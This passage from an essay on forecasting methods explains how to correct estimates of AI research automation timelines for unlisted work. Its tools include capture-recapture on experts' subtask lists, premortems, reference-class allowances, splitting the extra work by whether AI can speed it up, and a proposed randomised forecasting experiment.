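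The takeoff has not been observed, so AI 2027's estimates of how much human work lies between the superhuman coder and superintelligence remain untested. Tadepalli notes that the METR report concerns only the automation of AI research. Some people expect slow data collection in other fields to hold AI back even after AI research is automated, and a faster pace at Anthropic gives them little reason to change their minds.

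## Elicitation methods that allow for unlisted work

Asking forecasters for more detail doesn't reliably correct for missing work, because listing the parts of a task can lengthen a good estimate as readily as a bad one. In a better procedure, forecasters would estimate how much work is missing, look equally hard for shortcuts, and separate the work that AI can speed up from the work it can't. Researchers have tried several of the steps in the table separately, but nobody appears to have tested them together, or on forecasts of automated AI research.

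| Step | What researchers have tested | What is only a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate the whole task first | Spending predictions with and without a list | Using the method for AI forecasts |
| 2. Estimate the missing subtasks from how far experts' lists overlap | Counting defects in software documents | Counting subtasks of research |
| 3. Imagine that the project has failed | Effects on confidence and on the risks people name | Effects on the accuracy of dates |
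| 4. Look equally hard for shortcuts | Explaining two outcomes instead of one | Listing obstacles and shortcuts for AI research |
| 5. Set an allowance from past projects | Construction projects and sales forecasts | Choosing an allowance for AI research |
| 6. Divide the allowance by whether AI can speed up the work | Nothing | The whole step |
| 7. Widen the range and keep the parts correlated | How often people's ranges are too narrow | How much to widen an AI forecast |

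Suppose forecasters expect a step in AI progress to take four years if only humans did the research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did for the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher. The experts' lists in this example are invented.

### 1. Estimate the whole task first

Each forecaster gives a median and an 80% range for the whole task before seeing or writing any list of the work involved, because the list could influence any estimate made afterwards. Comparing the estimates from before and after the list shows how much it changed the forecast, but not which estimate is better.

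Forecasters can't tell from their own confidence whether making a list has improved their predictions. In the spending experiments by Peetz and colleagues, people who had made a list were about as confident as people who hadn't.

People asked for the whole first tend to stay close to that figure when they estimate the parts. A large team can avoid this by having some members estimate the whole and others work through the parts. For a single forecaster, Hickman recommends trying several breakdowns and averaging the answers, with more weight on the ones that make more sense. This still requires judgement, because the result depends on the kind of average used. Hickman's two estimates of the risk from AI, 16% and 1.7%, have an ordinary average of 9% and a geometric average of 5%.

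### 2. Estimate the missing subtasks from how far experts' lists overlap

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching some, marking them and letting them go. Later they catch a second group and count how many have marks. If few do, the population must be much larger than the first catch. This method is called capture-recapture, and in its simplest form

estimated total = (first catch × second catch) / marked animals in the second catch

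Experts' lists can serve as the catches. Suppose one expert lists 40 subtasks, another independently lists 35, and 20 appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first expert's subtasks. If the second expert also found half of all the subtasks, the total is 70 (40 × 35 / 20). The two lists contain 55 different subtasks, so about 15 are missing from both.

If the 55 listed subtasks add up to four years and the 15 missing ones are equally long on average, the corrected estimate is 4 × 70/55, or about 5.1 years. This correction is valid only if the original estimate covers the listed work alone. A forecaster who reached four years by intuition may have already allowed for unlisted work, in which case the correction would count it twice.

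Software engineers adopted capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The inspectors read the same document separately, and the overlap between the faults they find indicates how many they all missed.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, checked such estimates against known numbers of defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected requirements documents, one of which, for a cash machine, contained 29 defects. The researchers compared the true number with the estimate from every possible team of these inspectors. The estimates were usually too low. No version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, even the best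 version was typically off by more than 27%. With four or five, the best versions were typically off by 5–16%.

A forecasting team should therefore collect at least four lists. For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" estimate, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k experts,

estimated total = subtasks on any list + (k − 1)/k × subtasks on exactly one list

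For the two lists in the example, this gives 55 + ½ × 35, or 72.5, close to the first answer.

Estimates tend to be too low because experts have the same blind spots. The first formula is correct only if the subtasks one expert lists are no more likely than others to appear on the second expert's list. In practice, both experts remember the obvious ones. Suppose that a project really has 100 subtasks, 30 obvious and 70 obscure:

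| | Subtasks | First expert lists | Second expert lists | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 30 | 24 | 21 | about 17 |
| Obscure | 70 | 16 | 14 | about 3 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 35 | 20 |

The lists are the same length as before and have the same overlap, so the estimate is still 70. But 45 subtasks are missing instead of 15, and correcting for them properly would give 7.3 years. Subtasks that no expert could think of are an even bigger problem, because any number of them could exist without changing the lists.

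Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved the estimates with a correction factor based on experience. AI forecasters could look for a similar factor by practising on a finished project. Experts who hadn't worked on a particular AI model would list the subtasks of building it, and the company that built it would compare the total estimated from their lists with its records. The comparison would show how much experts overlook in current research, though they may overlook more in research that nobody has done yet.

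Recruiting experts from different specialities would reduce the shared blind spots but could cause the opposite error. If one expert lists mostly data work and another mostly hardware, their lists will barely overlap and the estimated total will be too high.

Subtasks are also harder to match than software defects. One expert may write "clean the data" where another writes "remove duplicates" and "filter out spam". Somebody has to decide which entries match, and the answer depends heavily on that decision:

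| Entries judged to match | Subtasks on either list | Estimated total | Missing | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60 | 93 | 33 | 6.2 years |
| 20 | 55 | 70 | 15 | 5.1 years |
| 25 | 50 | 56 | 6 | 4.5 years |

At least two people should do the matching separately, without knowing how their answers would affect the total. The length of the missing subtasks is also a guess. Experts probably remember the biggest subtasks first, and if the ones they forget are half as long as the ones they list, the corrected estimate falls to about 4.5 years.

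### 3. Imagine that the project has failed

After the experts hand in their lists, they search again for omissions. They can plan backward from the goal, which has made people's predictions about their own projects less optimistic. They can also hold a "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and each member writes down why. For AI research, the instruction might be: "It is 2032, and AI still can't do research without people. What held it up?"

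Consultants often recommend premortems, but Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on them thin. The best-known claim is that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for a failure when they imagine it as certain. Collins traced this claim to a 1989 experiment in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it as certain. The researchers did not check whether the reasons were good.

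The most useful test that Collins describes involved 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. Teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo, some by brainstorming and others by holding a premortem. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged the premortem teams to have found more risks that were both original and plausible. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at naming the surprises that had occurred in it. Anticipating such surprises is close to what AI forecasters need to do, although the teams were reviewing fairly ordinary engineering.

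Most other studies measured confidence. In one that Collins cites, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did. *Premortem light* reports that teams made fewer errors when they used a shorter premortem. None of these studies tested whether premortems make predictions of dates more accurate.

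A premortem can also direct attention to the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) compared premortems with other exercises in four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results or set themselves health and puzzle goals. Imagining failure made people less confident, but they blamed the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. AI researchers might similarly blame a war or new regulations and overlook the months their own training runs take. The instructions should therefore include a separate question about delays that arise within the research.

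People may also list obstacles and then ignore them. Wiese and colleagues cite one study in which thinking about obstacles lengthened time predictions and two in which it made no difference. They suggest that people who want to finish soon find reasons to dismiss unwelcome possibilities.

There is better evidence for a simpler prompt. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) asked people to write down two missing pieces of information that would help them answer a trivia question. In one experiment, students who did this were overconfident by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 23.5 for students who just answered. In another, 250 adults answered questions on randomly chosen subjects. The prompt cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on subjects where people were usually overconfident, but made no significant difference on the others.

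If the prompt works only where people are overconfident, it has an advantage over listing expenses, which also raised predictions that were already accurate. But the difference between the two kinds of subject was only marginally significant (p = 0.063), and trivia questions don't involve planning.

Walters and colleagues also explain that a prompt can only bring to mind unknowns that are "retrievable", meaning that people would recognise them as relevant if reminded. Retraining is an example for AI forecasters. A prompt can't bring to mind an obstacle that nobody has met yet, such as one that appears only when AI runs far more experiments than any company does now.

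The subtasks that experts find this way should count towards the 15 that capture-recapture predicted. If they find five, the lists contain 60 subtasks, ten are still missing, and the estimate stays at 5.1 years. If they find 25, the capture-recapture estimate was too low.

### 4. Look equally hard for shortcuts

Searching for missing work pushes the estimate only upward, so the same experts should spend as long looking for ways the work could turn out shorter. Their instructions could reverse the premortem: "It is mid-2027, and AI took over AI research much sooner than you expected. What made it possible?" They might name research methods that make whole subtasks unnecessary, or new ways for AI to speed up work.

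In the example, shortcuts that removed 15 average subtasks would cancel the correction and return the estimate to four years. The rest of the example assumes that the experts find no shortcuts.

Hirt and Markman's experiments support this step, since explaining a second outcome removed the bias that came from explaining one. But the exercise has to ask for causes. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked the owners of American businesses to predict their next three months' sales. Some first gave a lowest, low, middle, high and highest figure, with a probability for each. Their forecasts were no more accurate and no less optimistic than other owners'. Listing possible outcomes apparently doesn't make people consider what could cause each one.

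Spending equal time imagining success and failure may not balance a forecast. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students assess a university's plan for getting people to change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who did an unrelated task. Students who imagined that it had succeeded did not differ significantly from the unrelated-task group. The sample was small, but if imagined success generally has a weaker effect, a forecaster who spends ten minutes imagining each outcome will still end up too pessimistic.

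Experts should have equal time to list obstacles and shortcuts but no quota for either, since there may be more real obstacles than real shortcuts, or the reverse. People who have to list ten of each will add weak entries, and naming an implausible cause can make an outcome seem less likely than naming none.

### 5. Set an allowance from past projects

The experts should compare the estimated amount of missing work with how late similar projects have been. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise public projects, warns that appraisers tend to be too optimistic. It tells them to adjust their estimates explicitly, preferably with data from similar projects, and includes a table of suggested percentages for those who have no better data. The first row below is the capture-recapture estimate, for comparison.

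| Source of the allowance | Extra time | Four years becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture in the example | 27% | 5.1 years |
| Average overrun of software projects in most surveys | 30–40% | 5.2 to 5.6 years |
| British allowance for equipment and development projects | 10–54% | 4.4 to 6.2 years |
| British allowance for standard buildings | 1–4% | 4.0 to 4.2 years |

The British allowances are based on a 2002 review of large public projects. They may be out of date, because HM Treasury rewrote the main manual, *The Green Book* (2013), in February 2026. Equipment and development projects are the closest match to AI research and have the widest range of allowances. In the same table, their allowance for extra capital cost is 10–200%.

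These percentages already include unlisted work, along with mistakes about listed work. Adding a 35% software overrun to the capture-recapture correction would count the missing work twice and give 6.9 years. Forecasters should use one method to set the allowance and the other to check it. In the example, the 27% allowance is within the British range and slightly below the usual software overrun, so 5.1 years is reasonable but perhaps a little low. The allowances for unnamed gaps in AI 2027's timelines forecast were all proportionally smaller.

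There is good evidence that looking at past results makes forecasts less optimistic. Wiese and colleagues cite studies in which basing forecasts on similar past projects reduced overruns in large construction projects. The largest experiment is by Bloom and colleagues, who used records from a payments company to check business owners' sales forecasts. A random half of the owners had to look up their recent sales just before forecasting. This took under a minute and reduced their average optimism by about a third, from 11% to 7%. The benefit had disappeared by the next survey, about six months later, so forecasters may need to look at past results each time they forecast.

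The weakness of this step is the choice of projects. Official allowances are designed for plans made by people who often want their project approved, and someone predicting other people's research may be less optimistic. Research projects at AI companies would be a better reference class than buildings or ordinary software. The companies could make this comparison possible by publishing the planned and actual dates of past training runs and major experiments.

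### 6. Divide the allowance by whether AI can speed up the work

The corrected estimate is still in human-only time. To convert it into calendar time, forecasters have to divide the extra 1.1 years into work that AI can speed up and work that it can't. For each listed subtask, the experts could say whether 30 fast AI copies of every researcher would shorten it. They would say yes for debugging, but probably no for waiting for a training run to finish or for users to report problems. Forecasters could then use the share of listed subtasks that AI can't shorten as a first guess at the share for unlisted ones.

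With AI 2027's progress multipliers, the original four years of human work takes about 4.8 months, a tenth of the time. An extra subtask of average length then adds less than three days if AI can speed it up and 27 days if it can't. The first two rows of the table are for comparison, and the rest show two possible splits of the 15 missing subtasks between those AI can speed up and those it can't.

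| Missing subtasks | Added time | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.8 months |
| 15, all of which AI speeds up | 1.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 15, of which AI speeds up 14 | 2.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 15, of which AI speeds up 10 | 5.2 months | 10.0 months |

The same 15 subtasks can lengthen the gap by about a quarter or more than double it, depending on how much of the work AI can speed up. This matters even more later in takeoff. If AI 2027's estimate of 19 years of human work for the next gap left out the same proportion of subtasks, including them would add 5.2 years of human work. That work would take a month if AI could speed up all of it. If AI couldn't speed up one-fifteenth of it, it would take about five months, which is longer than the whole original gap.

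These figures assume that the slow subtasks happen one after another and hold up everything else. If researchers can do other work while they wait, the delay is shorter. Experts should also say which subtasks have to finish before others can start. Halstead's six-month minimum for some takeoffs allows for this kind of sequential delay.

No one has tested how well experts can make this division. They could err by assuming that a task will still need people because it does today, or by assuming, without considering how, that AI will remove a delay.

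### 7. Widen the range and keep the parts correlated

If the median moves from 4 to 5.1 years and the relative spread stays the same, the 80% range changes from 1.5–10 years to about 2–13 years. That is probably still too narrow, because people are usually overconfident about their ranges. In Bloom and colleagues' dashboard experiment, 41% of sales figures were below the lowest or above the highest amount that owners in the control group had named. Looking up past sales reduced that share by only about three percentage points.

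The variance of the business owners' predictions was about half of the true variance, so the standard deviation should have been about 1.4 times as large. If AI forecasters were equally overconfident on a logarithmic scale, the range in the example would need to run from 1.3 to 19 years. They may be better or worse than business owners, so they should replace this factor with one based on their own record once they have made enough forecasts. Without such a check, a forecaster can keep widening the range until no outcome could fall outside it.

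Adding up the subtasks can undo the widening. Suppose each of the 70 subtasks has the same relative uncertainty as the original four-year estimate. Treating them as independent gives a total with an 80% range of only 5.8 to 7.6 years, which would make the original estimate look almost impossible.

The simplest solution is to set the range for the total directly. Forecasters who simulate the parts should make them positively correlated, as Lifland and Jurkovic did for the gaps in their timelines model. These forecasters could choose the correlation by asking which other subtasks would run late if one did.

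### An experiment to measure the bias

A randomised experiment could measure whether listing changes forecasts of AI research and whether it improves them. The design proposed here would randomly divide 400 forecasters, ideally including AI researchers, into four equal groups. All would predict the same 40 clearly defined milestones, whose outcomes would be known within six months. For example, METR might report a time horizon above a certain length, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index might pass a certain level, or an AI might reproduce a newly published machine-learning result without help.

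| Group | Task before forecasting each milestone |
|---|---|
| Coarse | Rewrite the definition in their own words |
| Obstacles | List what could delay it |
| Accelerants | List what could bring it forward |
| Two-sided | List both, with half the time for each |

Everyone would spend the same amount of time on each milestone, so that extra thinking alone couldn't explain a difference between groups. The payment for accuracy should also be the same in every group, because in another experiment by Bloom and colleagues, offering as little as $25 to $50 for an accurate forecast reduced average optimism by more than half.

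For each milestone, participants would give the probability that it happens within two, four and six months. This has an advantage over asking for a date, because researchers can score every answer after six months even if the milestone hasn't happened. They would measure three outcomes:

- The bias is the average probability minus the share of milestones that happened. A positive figure means that the group expected progress to be too fast.
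- The Brier score is the average of (probability − result)², where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.
- Overconfidence is how much more often than stated the forecasts near 0% and 100% turn out wrong.

A random half of each group would also see how quickly AI had approached the milestone so far. This would test the claim that trends already contain the hidden steps. The three positions predict different results:

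| Position | Coarse group | Effect of listing obstacles | Effect of seeing the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse forecasts omit work | Expects progress too soon | Lowers probabilities and improves scores | Doesn't fully remove the need for a list |
| Long lists mislead the other way | Roughly right or too slow | Lowers probabilities and worsens scores | No clear prediction |
| Trends contain the hidden steps | Depends on how well people know the trend | Doesn't improve scores once people have seen the trend | Improves scores |

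Lists might also just push forecasts toward whichever side they describe. Obstacles would then lower the probabilities and accelerants would raise them, regardless of which milestones the coarse group had misjudged, and the two-sided group's forecasts would end up close to the coarse group's. If lists instead remind people of important things they had overlooked, the two-sided group should score better than the coarse group, even if its average probability is the same.

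The researchers could also use a method similar to that of Walters and colleagues to test whether listing obstacles helps only where people are too optimistic. They would use half of the coarse group to find the types of milestone that people expect too soon. They would then compare the other half with the obstacles group, separately for those types and for the rest. Using different people for the two steps prevents chance errors in the first half from looking like an improvement from listing obstacles.

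Four hundred participants should be enough to detect a modest shift. If participants' average probabilities have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 3.4 points from listing obstacles. This calculation compares the combined obstacles and two-sided groups with the other two groups.

Finding out which forecasts are more accurate is much harder, because the milestones depend on one another. A single strong new model could reach many of them at once. If the correlation between results is 0.2, the share of the 40 milestones that happen has a standard error of about 23 percentage points, compared with 8 if they are independent. A group that lists obstacles could therefore be more accurate just because progress was slow in those six months, and the result could reverse if progress was fast. Researchers would need to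 repeat the experiment over several periods before concluding that coarse forecasts are biased.

Supporters of each position should write down beforehand how large an effect they expect. Bloom and colleagues asked economists to predict the results of their experiments, and the economists expected improvements in accuracy at least twice as large as the actual ones. Bloom and colleagues admit they were also too optimistic.

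AI companies could run a better version on their own research projects. Many of these last for months, involve waiting and unforeseen work, and are delayed for reasons specific to each project, so their results would depend less on the overall pace of AI. Researchers from other teams could do the same four tasks and then forecast when each project will finish. The companies could later compare the lists with what delayed each project to see how much of the delay came from work nobody listed.
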